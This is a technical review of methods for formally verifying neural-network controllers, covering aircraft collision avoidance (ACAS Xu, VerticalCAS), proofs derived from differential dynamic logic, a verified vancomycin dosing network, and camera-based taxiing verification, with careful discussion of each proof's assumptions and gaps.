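The number of cells is the product of the number of segments along each dimension, so every new variable multiplies it. If the intruder in VerticalCAS could climb or descend, and its vertical rate also had 43 segments, the 653,600 cells would become about 28 million. If HorizontalCAS covered the full range of speeds in steps of 100 feet per second, as in Bak and Tran's coarsest grid, it would have 11 × 12 = 132 times as many cells, or almost 10 billion. At the same computing time per cell, the queries would take about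 30,000 CPU-hours, which a large computing cluster could handle. But dividing each of 1,000 pixel values into two segments gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells, or about 10³⁰¹, which is too many for any computer to enumerate.

Julian and Kochenderfer tested how late HorizontalCAS could start reacting to an intruder, as it might if it were busy with another aircraft. The proof still held if the system had 24 seconds before the intruder could come within 2,000 feet of an ownship flying straight, but not if it had 20. Cells more than 24 seconds out could therefore be much coarser, which would reduce the verification work.

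Working backwards from collision states helps more, because it limits the search to states that lead to a collision. Bak and Tran applied their method to the larger ACAS Xu networks at the two fixed speeds of HorizontalCAS. They divided the collision states into 38,400 partitions, one for each combination of 16 position cells, 240 headings, five previous advisories and two kinds of vertical motion. The program proved all of them safe in 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or at most about 2 CPU-hours. Each check only required running a network once on a rounded input, instead of proving a property for a whole box of inputs.

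### Rounding the input turns proof into enumeration

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, round each input before passing it to the network. If f is the network and q is a function that moves each input to the nearest value on a grid, the deployed software computes f(q(x)) instead of f(x). The software can receive infinitely many inputs, but the network receives only grid points. Running the network on the relevant grid points and checking the outputs is therefore enough to prove any property of a single evaluation.

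They trained two networks on a HorizontalCAS table that they had extended to four values for each speed. Its grid has 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and 4 × 4 speeds, which makes 860,672 points. Running the smaller network on every point took 0.384 seconds on one processor core, and running the larger took 0.866 seconds. One such pass is enough to check any number of open-loop properties at once. For one of the ten properties from 2017, ReluVal needed 0.6 seconds on the smaller network and 171 seconds on the larger, while enumeration took 0.002 seconds on either.

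Enumeration also accounts for floating-point rounding, which can make the deployed software's outputs differ from those assumed in a proof, because an engineer can run the actual flight software on its processor. The network must have few inputs, though, or the grid becomes too large to enumerate.

A proof about a region may have to include grid points just outside it, because inputs inside the region can round to them. The property that Jia and Rinard timed restricts the intruder's direction to between −0.4 and −0.14 radians, and nearby grid values are −0.471, −0.314 and −0.157. An intruder at −0.395 is inside the region but rounds to −0.471, which is outside. Their definition includes that value, but the 60 points they checked match the number of grid points strictly inside the region. By the grid values for this table, the definition calls for 90. The extra 30 take almost no time to run,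 and the sweep over the whole grid includes them anyway.

### A table for the network's mistakes

The obvious specification for a network that imitates a table is that it always gives the table's advice, but no trained network has met this specification exactly. A *safety net* is a small table that stores the correct answer wherever the network has not been proved to agree with the full table. During operation, the software looks up the current input in the safety net, uses the stored advisory if there is one, and otherwise runs the network.

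*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) combines neural networks with a safety net for ACAS Xu. Christensen and colleagues report that they fixed the speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and τ at zero, and divided the three remaining inputs into 304,000 boxes with table entries at the corners. For each box, a verifier compared the network's possible advisories with those in the table. A fast, incomplete tool checked the boxes first, and two SMT solvers checked those it left undecided. Boxes without a proof went into the safety net. The two best networks agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. Covering the speeds as well, at the 12 values of each in the certified tables, would have required 11 × 11 = 121 times as many boxes, or about 37 million.

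Christensen and colleagues dropped the boxes. They compared network and table at every grid point of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, for all values of τ:

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points, all networks together | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Approximate entries in the safety net | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of networks and safety net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

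These rates don't show that the newer networks are better, because the tables are different and much simpler. HorizontalCAS has a single speed for each aircraft. Christensen and colleagues estimate that with a grid about as fine over the full range of ACAS Xu, each network would have to cover 1.2 billion states instead of 53,792.

The guarantee does not depend on the network's accuracy. Even if the network were wrong everywhere, the system would still be correct, because the safety net would contain the entire table. Training can therefore use every grid point, and overfitting does no harm. A more accurate network only makes the system smaller, because the safety net then holds less of the table.

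The safety-net design saves less memory than the headline figures suggest. Christensen and colleagues report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS, but they are comparing it with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs. Julian and Kochenderfer's table for HorizontalCAS, scores included, took up only 40.6 MB. The new networks learn only the winning advisory, which a plain list with one byte per grid point could store in 2.2 MB for HorizontalCAS and 36.5 MB for VerticalCAS. Both lists are smaller than the corresponding safety-net system. A more compact file format would shrink the VerticalCAS system to an estimated 20 MiB, so the design could still save memory on larger tables, but these two cases don't establish that it would.

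### Between the grid points

Aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point. A proof over boxes covers every state inside them, but the table has entries only at the corners, so someone has to decide which advisories count as correct in between. Damour and colleagues accept any advisory that the table gives at a corner of the box. In most boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, so the network must give that one. If one corner has strong left and another has strong right, the network can give either anywhere in the box and still pass.

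Christensen and colleagues' software rounds its inputs, so every state gets the verified answer for its nearest grid point. Without rounding, a check at grid points proves nothing about the states between them. At long range, the HorizontalCAS grid has distances of 40,000 and 48,000 feet and directions 9 degrees apart. For an intruder at 43,900 feet and 4 degrees from straight ahead, rounding gives the advice for one at 40,000 feet straight ahead, although the intruder is more than 3,000 feet to the side. At that distance there is time to correct the advice, but between 1,000 and 1,500 feet, rounding can still shift the distance by 250 feet.

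*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* describes the original design as interpolating between grid points rather than rounding. It averages the scores at the surrounding points, giving nearer points more weight, and then picks the best action. Christensen and colleagues say they deliberately departed from this by rounding. However, Boniol and colleagues describe the operational ACAS Xu as using the nearest point. If they are right, rounding reproduces the real system, but if the system interpolates, "100% correct" holds only at the grid points. Jia and Rinard cite simulations in which rounding gave effective advice, which is reassuring but not a proof.

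Agreement with a table is also an open-loop property. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that aircraft stay apart, but for other networks and without rounding, so their proof doesn't apply to the safety-net version. Proving the same for that version would require a method like Bak and Tran's, which follows a rounded controller through time.

### Compressing the table exactly

The binary decision diagrams of Boniol and colleagues are a direct alternative to the safety net, since they also reproduce the table at every grid point but need no network. The states in each certified table combine 41 distances, 39 × 39 angles, 12 × 12 speeds and 10 values of τ, and 30 bits are enough to number them. A decision diagram tests these bits one at a time and follows one of two branches after each test until it reaches an answer.

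The diagram's size depends on how often two branches lead to identical parts, which it can share. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so Boniol and colleagues number the states with a Gray code, in which consecutive values differ in a single bit. Automatically reordering the tests cut one table's diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. Each table shrinks from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, or about a fifth of a bit per state, although part of the reduction comes from leaving out the scores.

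Boniol and colleagues turned the diagrams into C code and compared its output with every table entry. On a desktop computer, a decision took 0.45 microseconds on average, compared with 1.6 microseconds for the networks. Proving a property is also easy. The program builds a second diagram of the states that would violate the property and intersects it with the first. If the intersection is empty, the property holds. This works for conditions that no box can express, such as "the intruder is slower than the ownship".

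The missing scores matter when there are several intruders. But networks trained only to name the winning advisory, like those of Christensen and colleagues, don't supply the scores either, so the lack of scores is no reason to choose such networks. Decision diagrams and safety nets both depend on a table that gives the right answer for every state, and most tasks for which engineers want a neural network have no such table.

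### Closed-loop tools in 2026

Newer tools for closed-loop properties begin with a set of starting states and split it only where necessary, instead of filling the whole domain with cells in advance. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the branch-and-bound approach of the best network verifiers to *neural feedback systems*, which are physical systems controlled by a neural network. Its tool, CLIPPER, builds a chain with one copy of the network and the equations of motion for each time step, then computes outer bounds on the states along the chain. Where those bounds are too loose, it can split the problem on the value of a state variable, at the start or at a later step, or on whether a unit in the network is on or off.

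Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, with between 2 and 12 state variables. Eight of the problems have a property that holds, and CLIPPER proved six of them. In the other four the property fails, so a tool only had to compute the reachable states, which CLIPPER did each time. One of these four is an aircraft model with 12 variables, which took 14.6 seconds for 20 steps. A grid with ten segments per variable would have had a trillion cells. The next best tool, CORA, solved eight of the 12 problems and often computed tighter sets. No tool solved a quadrotor problem with 12 variables or a spacecraft docking problem with only four, so the number of variables is not the only obstacle.

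Other recent methods also mix techniques. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) divides the starting states into equal cells and simulates many samples from each, which takes little compute and finds most failures. It then uses forward and backward analysis. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward analysis with new algorithms for backward analysis. These algorithms compute a set that contains every state leading to a given target, and a smaller set of states that certainly lead there. When the target is unsafe, the larger set can be used to rule out failures and the smaller one to confirm them.

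Unlike the VerticalCAS proof, CLIPPER's results cover only a finite horizon, between 10 and 50 steps in the competition. Running the tool for more steps lengthens the chain, and the outer limits tend to loosen along it. To cover all time, a user would have to show that all the states reachable at some step lie within a set already proved safe at an earlier step, so that the same argument can repeat indefinitely.

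## Deriving the network's specification from a proof about the system

For many physical systems, control theorists have already found sets of states in which a suitable controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) builds on these results. Its method, VerSAILLE, takes a proof that a whole class of controllers is safe and derives from it the property a network needs to belong to that class. This gives engineers a way to find ψ, the specification of the network alone, which the scheme of Daggitt and colleagues leaves to the user.

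### The permitted actions of a following car

The running example is adaptive cruise control. A car follows another that drives at constant speed, and the two must never touch. At least once every T seconds, a controller picks an acceleration between −b, the hardest braking, and some maximum. Constant braking would be safe, but the car would fall behind, so engineers might train a network to balance safety against comfort or energy use.

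The safety proof is about a *control envelope*, not the network. The envelope specifies which accelerations are permitted in each state and leaves the choice among them open. Teuber and colleagues' envelope always permits full braking. It permits zero acceleration under one condition and any acceleration in the range under another.

A simple condition of this kind follows from the braking distance. Write p for the gap between the cars and u for the speed at which it is closing. Under full braking, the gap shrinks by another u²/(2b) before it stops closing, so a collision is avoidable as long as

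p > u²/(2b).

If the controller picks acceleration a and holds it for T seconds, the gap becomes p − uT − aT²/2 and the closing speed becomes u + aT. If the cars are still closing at that point, there must again be enough room to brake:

p − uT − aT²/2 > (u + aT)²/(2b).

Suppose b is 5 m/s², T is 1 second, and the cars are 25 metres apart and closing at 10 m/s. With zero acceleration, the gap after one second is 15 metres and braking takes 10 metres, so the envelope permits it. With an acceleration of 2 m/s², the gap is 14 metres and the closing speed is 12 m/s. Braking then takes 14.4 metres, so the envelope forbids it. The maximum acceleration it permits here is about 1.86 m/s².

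The states with enough room to brake form an invariant, because every permitted action leads back to one of them. Teuber and colleagues prove their own version in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for *differential dynamic logic*. This logic is for reasoning about programs that mix discrete steps, such as choosing an acceleration, with differential equations, such as those for the cars' motion. The proof covers any number of decisions, so its guarantee has no time limit.

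### From the proof to a query

An older method called ModelPlex turns an envelope into a formula about the state and the chosen action. The envelope permits any action that satisfies the formula. Engineers had used such formulas to check a controller's decisions while it was running. VerSAILLE uses them before deployment, with a network verifier checking whether the network's action violates the formula in any state inside the invariant.

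The specification must be restricted to states within the invariant. Outside it, the cars are already too close for full braking to prevent a collision, so no network could satisfy the specification.

The soundness theorem requires that the proof about the envelope is valid, that the formula is correctly extracted from the envelope, and that the envelope preserves the invariant. If these conditions hold and a sound verifier reports that the query has no solution, the system with the network in place of the envelope is safe for unlimited time from the same starting states. The theorem follows by induction. Inside the invariant, the network picks only actions that the envelope permits, and the existing proof shows that those actions keep the system inside the invariant.

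To state this inside the logic, Teuber and colleagues define a program that computes exactly what the network computes, which they call its *nondeterministic mirror*. Nobody has to reason about the mirror by hand, because the verifier checks the only property that has to be proved about it. The theorem covers most common types of network, including those with smooth units such as the sigmoid, but the implementation handles only ReLU networks.

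Reachability tools work poorly on this example at the edge of the invariant, where only hard braking keeps the car safe and even a slight overestimate of the set of possible states extends outside the invariant. VerSAILLE doesn't compute the car's motion during verification, because the proof about the envelope already covers it.

### Curved boundaries and how Mosaic splits them

The condition for the following car contains the square of u and the product of a and u, so the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions is curved. Most network verifiers accept only linear inequalities. They also require a fixed format, with one set of conditions on the inputs followed by a list of alternatives for the outputs, whereas formulas extracted from envelopes combine "and" and "or" in any order.

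Teuber and colleagues therefore built Mosaic, which breaks such a query into pieces that an ordinary verifier can handle:

1. It encloses each curved boundary between two boundaries made of straight pieces.
2. It cuts the input space into tiles, so that a single set of linear input conditions applies in each, and collects all the unsafe outputs for each tile.
3. It passes each tile to an ordinary verifier. If no tile has a counterexample, the property holds.
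4. If there is a counterexample, it may exist only because the straight boundaries are approximate. Mosaic therefore looks at the region around it where every ReLU stays on or stays off. The network is a single linear function there, so an SMT solver can test the exact curved condition with only the network's few inputs as unknowns.

The last step makes the method complete, meaning that, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a real counterexample. The tiles greatly reduce the number of queries. For the collision-avoidance query below, Mosaic produced about 19,000 separate queries, while a simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

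On cruise control, their tool took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and on how closely the straight pieces followed the curves. They also trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, but the tool proved it unsafe in large parts of the input space because the network couldn't handle certain unlikely gusts.

### Collision avoidance with a level intruder

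A suitable envelope already existed for aircraft. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out when a vertical advisory is safe. For an advisory to climb, they trace the lowest path that an obedient pilot could fly. On this path, the aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until it reaches the advised rate, then holds that rate. A pilot who accelerates harder or climbs faster ends up higher. The advisory is safe if the intruder is more than 100 feet below this path whenever it is within 500 feet of the aircraft horizontally.

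For example, an aircraft in level flight that is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute reaches that rate after about 3.1 seconds and has gained about 111 feet after 6 seconds. If a level intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally at that moment, the advisory is safe as long as the intruder is less than 11 feet above the altitude where the climb began. Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that no near collision occurs if every advisory meets its safety condition. The proof of this basic version assumes that the pilot responds at once, the aircraft approach head-on, and the intruder keeps a constant velocity.

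Teuber and colleagues used this envelope to check a set of vertical collision-avoidance networks, each with six layers of 45 units. They covered every level intruder within 8,000 feet of the ownship's altitude and between 6 and 40 seconds away, for vertical speeds of the ownship up to 100 feet per second. There is one network for each previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
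|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | – | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | – | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

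In one counterexample, the ownship is following an advisory to climb when the network switches to advising a descent. A near collision follows six seconds later. In Jeannin and colleagues' model, every encounter starts in the safe region of the advisory already in force. Repeating that advisory is therefore always safe, but here the network replaced it with an unsafe one.

The number of regions is a poor measure of how unsafe a network is. Each region is a set of states where the network computes a single linear function, so the count depends partly on how finely the network divides its inputs. A few large regions could cover more states than thousands of small ones.

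The two positive results are also weaker than the word "safe" suggests, because the analysis leaves out the "clear of conflict" advisory. That advisory does not limit the pilot's vertical speed, so the basic envelope has no safe region for it. A network that issued "clear of conflict" seconds before a collision would still pass. The results also assume that the intruder flies level. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for "do not climb" and "do not descend" as well.

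### Why reachability gave a different answer

Julian and Kochenderfer had proved by reachability analysis that VerticalCAS keeps the ownship away from an intruder in level flight. These counterexamples don't contradict that proof, in part because the networks are different. At four bytes per parameter, networks of the size that Teuber and colleagues checked would need almost four times as much memory as those in the reachability proof.

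The two methods also examine different states. The reachability proof covers only states that the networks' own advice could lead to. VerSAILLE checks every state in the invariant, including some that the network's earlier advice would never produce. For example, the network might fail when an intruder is close and the last advisory was to climb, but never order a climb in the encounters that bring an intruder that close.

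The envelope also has a stricter definition of safety, requiring an advisory to prevent a near collision even if the pilot follows it forever, whereas reachability accepts a poor advisory if a later one corrects it in time. Jeannin and colleagues also derived more liberal regions for advisories that a later one can correct, but Teuber and colleagues used the stricter regions. The envelope also allows a pilot to accelerate much harder than advised, which the VerticalCAS proof did not.

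A counterexample from VerSAILLE is therefore a bad decision in a particular state, and someone still has to check whether a real encounter can reach that state. But a proof over the whole invariant is more useful than a reachability proof when something unexpected happens. If a pilot ignores an advisory for a few seconds, the aircraft may enter a state that the reachability analysis didn't cover, but the invariant proof still applies if that state is in the invariant.

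### Actions that are slightly off

The 2024 guarantee assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that some envelopes are safe only under this idealisation. Its simplest example is a robot at distance p from a wall, which may choose any forward speed v with p − Tv ≥ 0. In exact arithmetic, the robot never goes through the wall. But once it reaches the wall, the only permitted speed is zero, and the slightest forward error pushes it through. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because small errors in the same direction eventually use up any margin.

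The robot must be able to back away. If it can, and the error in its speed is at most δ, the condition p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0 always leaves it a safe choice. Teuber and colleagues call an envelope robust if there is always an action that keeps the system safe for every error within the bounds.

Their own 2024 cruise-control envelope, in the version with continuously variable acceleration, was not robust to errors in the output, and they had to repair it. The hand-derived condition for the following car has the same weakness. When the gap is barely larger than the braking distance, the condition permits almost nothing but full braking, and if the brakes deliver slightly less, the car leaves the invariant. They found limited robustness for the collision-avoidance envelope.

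With a robust envelope, the verifier treats the error as one more unknown and has to prove that the network's action is safe for every error within the bound. A tool called Daisy then chooses how many bits the hardware uses for each operation, so that the total rounding error stays within that bound. This extends the guarantee from an idealised network to the arithmetic on a chip, but the guarantee still depends on the equations of motion being correct.

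### One specification for two tools

In VerSAILLE, KeYmaera X produces the proof about the system, and a separate verifier produces the proof about the network. Daggitt and colleagues point out that people then combine the two by hand. If someone mistypes a constant or forgets to convert units, each tool may prove a true statement that is unrelated to the other's.

In the Vehicle language, the user writes the network's specification once, in physical units, along with the conversion to the network's inputs. The compiler translates the specification into queries for the verifier Marabou and statements for a theorem prover. It can also produce a *loss function*, the quantity to be minimised in training, so that the network learns from the specification as well as from data. Daggitt and colleagues note that, without such a tool, people usually write the specification separately for each of these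 purposes and judge informally whether the versions agree.

The 2026 version exports to the theorem provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Daggitt and colleagues proved the cross-wind car safe in all four. In Isabelle/HOL, the network's property is a named assumption, which keeps it separate from the prover's global axioms.

Vehicle can express nonlinear specifications like those from VerSAILLE, but the nonlinear verifiers don't yet support VNN-LIB 2.0, the format that Vehicle needs. For now, users have to find a linear property of the network that is strong enough to prove the whole system safe. Such a property exists for drug dosing.

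### A dose limit from the peak concentration

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections, and its range of safe and effective doses is narrow. Low doses may fail to cure the patient, and high concentrations can damage the kidneys. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway et al., 2026) verifies a network that chooses each dose based on the concentration of the drug in the patient's blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The paper proves that the concentration never exceeds a limit C_safe, however long the treatment lasts.

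They use a *one-compartment model*, which treats the body as a single volume V. The patient's body absorbs the drug at a rate set by a constant k_a and eliminates it at a rate set by k_e. At time t after a dose D, that dose contributes a concentration of

C(D, t) = D · k_a / (V(k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t)).

The contribution rises while the body absorbs the dose and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives k_e·e^(−k_e·t) = k_a·e^(−k_a·t), so the peak comes at

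t* = ln(k_a/k_e) / (k_a − k_e).

Substituting this back, most of the terms cancel, and the peak is

C(D, t*) = D · e^(−k_e·t*) / V.

So the peak is a constant m = e^(−k_e·t*)/V times the dose. Write c for the concentration when the network makes its decision and f(c) for the dose it picks, with the other inputs held fixed. The contract is

c + m·f(c) ≤ C_safe whenever 0 ≤ c ≤ C_safe.

This is linear in the network's input and output, so Marabou can check it. All the exponentials are in m. The specification replaces them with close rational bounds, and Rocq proves that the bounds are correct.

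The system proof also requires at least t* between doses. Every earlier dose has therefore peaked by the time a new one is given, so their combined contribution is c at that time and falls afterwards. The new dose adds at most m·f(c), so the total stays within the limit until the next dose. The concentration is then again between 0 and C_safe, and the same argument applies. The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous physical system with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time.

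The exported file has k_a = 4.5, k_e = 3.5, V = 10 and a limit of 30. The peak then comes at t* ≈ 0.25, and m is about 0.0415. The network may give a dose of up to about 241 at a concentration of 20, but only about 24 at 29.

### The last one per cent below the limit

Marabou didn't check the contract in quite this form. To prove that a sum is at most 30, a verifier has to rule out values strictly above 30, and Marabou can't handle strict inequalities in its queries. Sirman and colleagues therefore asked for a sum strictly *below* 30. That is impossible at the top of the range, since at c = 30 even a dose of zero gives exactly 30. They split the range in two:

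- For concentrations up to 29.7, the sum c + m·f(c) must be less than 30.
- From 29.7 to 30, the dose must be less than 0.001.

For the same reason, the requirement that doses are never negative became a requirement that they are always positive. Taken literally, the exported properties now contradict the contract at one point, a concentration of exactly 30, where any positive dose brings the sum above 30. The excess is at most 0.0415 × 0.001, or about 0.00004, which is too small to matter clinically, but it makes the theorem's hypothesis false at that point.

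Sirman and colleagues deal with this by counting any dose below 0.001 as zero, and they report a Rocq proof that the split properties are sufficient. The argument works if the device also gives no dose when the network's output is below 0.001. The exported specification bounds the output but doesn't include this rule, so an engineer has to build it into the device's software.

With these constants, the excess couldn't build up over many doses. The file sets the interval between doses to 2, about eight times t*, and by then a dose's contribution has fallen by more than 99% from its peak. After the first interval, the concentration at each dosing time is below 1% of the limit, so the drug hardly accumulates. This makes the example less demanding than it looks, because accumulation is the main reason for wanting a proof over unlimited time.

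Another gap arises at the start of treatment. The theorem bounds the sum of the doses the network has given. Drug already in the patient's blood limits the first dose but isn't part of this sum. The argument can include this drug if its concentration is already falling, but not if the patient took a dose shortly before treatment began and is still absorbing it.

### What the dosing proof assumes

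The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the one-compartment model, and more accurate models of vancomycin have several compartments. The model also describes a dose taken by mouth, whereas hospitals usually give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections. The model's constants stay fixed throughout treatment, although k_e depends on how well the kidneys work, and vancomycin can damage them. If k_e halves from 3.5 to 1.75, the peak per unit of dose rises from 0.0415 to about 0.055, and the largest dose permitted for a patient with no drug in the blood produces a peak of almost 40 instead of 30.

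The proof also assumes that the network receives the exact concentration. The contract for the cross-wind car had a term for sensor error, but this one doesn't. If the reading is 1 unit too low, the contract allows a peak 1 unit above the limit.

The proof covers only adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, with a temperature between 36.5 and 40 °C and a white blood cell count between 7,500 and 20,000 per microlitre. Temperature and white blood cell count change during an illness. If a patient's fever rises to 40.5 °C, Marabou's proof no longer covers the next dose.

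Sirman and colleagues describe the method as generic across patients. This is true of the Rocq proof, which holds for any positive constants with k_a ≠ k_e. But the certificate covers only one network and one set of constants, so a patient with different constants requires a new verifier run, which the network may fail.

The theorem doesn't require the treatment to work. A network that always gave a tiny dose would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on simulated data from 50 patients and didn't evaluate how well it treats infections, because their aim was to demonstrate the verification.

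### Trusting the verifier's answer

As with the cross-wind car, the theorem prover doesn't check the verifier's result. Rocq accepts it as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could make the final theorem false. Rounding is one possible source of error, because verifiers usually compute in floating-point numbers and can therefore be wrong even about a network defined in exact arithmetic.

Verifying an entire verifier would be close to impossible, but a verifier can output evidence for a much simpler program to check. Marabou does this. To prove a property, it splits the problem into cases until the linear constraints in each case contradict each other. For each case, it outputs a list of numbers by which to multiply the equations so that their sum makes the contradiction obvious.

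Suppose a case contains the equation 2x − z − y = 0, with x at most 1.5 and z at least 0, and a counterexample would need y to be at least 4. The left-hand side is then at most 3 − 0 − 4 = −1, so it can't be zero. Finding the right multipliers can require a long search, but checking them takes only simple arithmetic.

The first program to check this evidence was written in C++, used floating-point numbers and had not been proved correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, replaced it with one that uses exact arithmetic. They proved in Imandra that if the new checker accepts the evidence, the constraints have no solution. On two benchmarks, using it took between 4.5 and 5 times as long on average as the original verification and checking.

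That is a modest overhead for a safety-critical device. But Vehicle doesn't yet import such evidence, so the vancomycin theorem still depends on Marabou being right. Daggitt and colleagues expect to add this in future. Even with a checked proof, we would still have to trust Vehicle's translation and the software that runs the network on the device.

### Learning the invariant instead

VerSAILLE needs an expert who has already found an envelope and an invariant, and the dosing proof needed someone to notice that the peak is proportional to the dose. An alternative is to train a second network to represent the invariant. A *barrier function* g assigns a number to each state x, such that:

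- g(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state,
- g(x) > 0 in every unsafe state,
- if g(x) ≤ 0 now, then g is still at most 0 after the next step.

The states with g(x) ≤ 0 are then an invariant that contains no unsafe state. For the following car, u²/(2b) − p comes directly from the physics and is almost a barrier function while the gap is closing. A *Lyapunov function* is similar but is used to prove that a system settles to a target state. It is zero at that state, positive elsewhere, and decreases as the system moves, like the energy of a pendulum with friction.

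Training only makes these conditions likely, so someone still has to prove them for every state. For a system that moves continuously, the last condition concerns how g changes as the system follows its equations of motion. This condition is nonlinear because it combines the slope of one network, the output of another and the physics. Teuber and colleagues reported in 2024 that some work on continuous systems had skipped this proof and that the rest had managed it only for simple linear controllers. Related methods for unlimited time had not handled networks with more than 30 units in similar settings, compared with 270 in the collision-avoidance networks. Teuber and colleagues suggest that Mosaic could also check learned barrier functions.

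The tools have improved since. Daggitt and colleagues cite a 2025 verifier, by Shi and colleagues, that extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. Sirman and colleagues cite work from March 2026 by Zhang and colleagues, who use SMT solvers to verify polynomial and neural barrier functions for systems such as power networks and robot arms. Models of these systems combine differential equations with algebraic constraints that must hold at every moment.

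Daggitt and colleagues object that the central part of such a safety argument is itself an unverified network that people can't interpret. This is a fair criticism of work that skips the proof. Once a verifier has established all three conditions, the system is safe even if nobody can read the barrier function, though an unreadable function is still harder to review. An engineer who sees the condition p > u²/(2b) can tell at once that it relies on the brakes delivering b, and can ask what happens on a wet road. If the same assumption is in the equations used to train and verify a barrier network, the engineer has to look for it there, because it isn't visible in the network's parameters.

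## Verifying a camera-based network over images from a generative model

The networks in the earlier examples receive a few numbers, each with a physical meaning, such as a distance, a speed or a drug concentration. A colour image of 200 by 360 pixels contains 216,000 numbers, and pictures of a runway are as hard to specify in pixels as the red lights in the braking example. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to model the range of real images a system might encounter, so someone has to construct an input region before any proof can start.

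### What pixel-level proofs cover

In 2021, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, tried to certify small regions around known photographs for an image classifier that Boeing had developed. The network has about 100,000 neurons. It takes colour images of 255 by 255 pixels and labels the object in each one as a person, a vehicle or something new. They picked 20 correctly classified images and gave a complete verifier two hours for each query:

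| Largest change to any pixel value | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

These changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart, so the regions in the first two rows contain no image a camera could record except the photograph itself.

Kouvaros and colleagues also verified a Boeing network that decides whether to abort a landing. It has only eight inputs, which are the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft and of a vehicle on the ground. Each query took less than half a second. The network is also much smaller, with 256 hidden units, so the number of inputs explains only part of the difference.

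Faster verifiers would allow larger regions around each photograph, but verifying a network that steers a taxiing aircraft requires a different kind of region. When the aircraft rolls a metre to the left, the lines on the taxiway shift across the picture, and many pixels change from dark to light. The new picture is ordinary but far from the old one in pixel values. A region large enough to include it could also include pictures from positions where the correct steering command is different, and then no network could satisfy the specification. Kouvaros and colleagues call for richer specifications, including *semantic variation*, meaning changes in an image that correspond to changes in the world, such as the camera's position or the lighting.

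### TaxiNet and its generator

TaxiNet is a network from Boeing that helps an aircraft follow the centreline while taxiing. From a camera image, it estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, p, and the angle between its heading and the centreline, θ. A simple formula then sets the steering angle φ:

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂,

where p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates, in metres and degrees. The aircraft moves according to

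p′ = p + v Δt sin θ and θ′ = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) uses a speed v of 5 m/s, a distance L of 5 metres between the front and back wheels, and a Δt of 0.05 seconds. The controller picks a new steering angle once per second.

Suppose the aircraft is 5 metres off centre and parallel to the centreline. If the estimates are correct, the steering angle is −3.7 degrees. Over the next second, the aircraft turns about 3.7 degrees towards the centreline but moves only 15 centimetres closer to it. If the estimate of p is wrong by 1 metre, the steering angle is wrong by 0.74 degrees.

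The equations of motion are easy to verify, and the difficulty is the camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replace it with a second neural network. (This is not the Katz who led the work on *Reluplex*.) Their method has four steps:

1. Train a *generator*, a network that takes p, θ and two extra numbers called *latent variables*, and produces an image. The latent variables have no assigned meaning. They let the generator produce different images for the same position, as differences in lighting or surface would. During training, another network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator is adjusted until that becomes difficult.
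2. Join the generator's output to TaxiNet's input. The result is a single network that takes four numbers and returns p̂ and θ̂.
3. Divide the possible values of p and θ into cells, and use a verifier to bound the steering angle over each cell and all values of the latent variables.
4. Use these bounds to compute which cells the aircraft can reach, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for collision avoidance.

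The image is now an internal layer of the joined network. More pixels make the network larger, but the region to verify still has only four dimensions.

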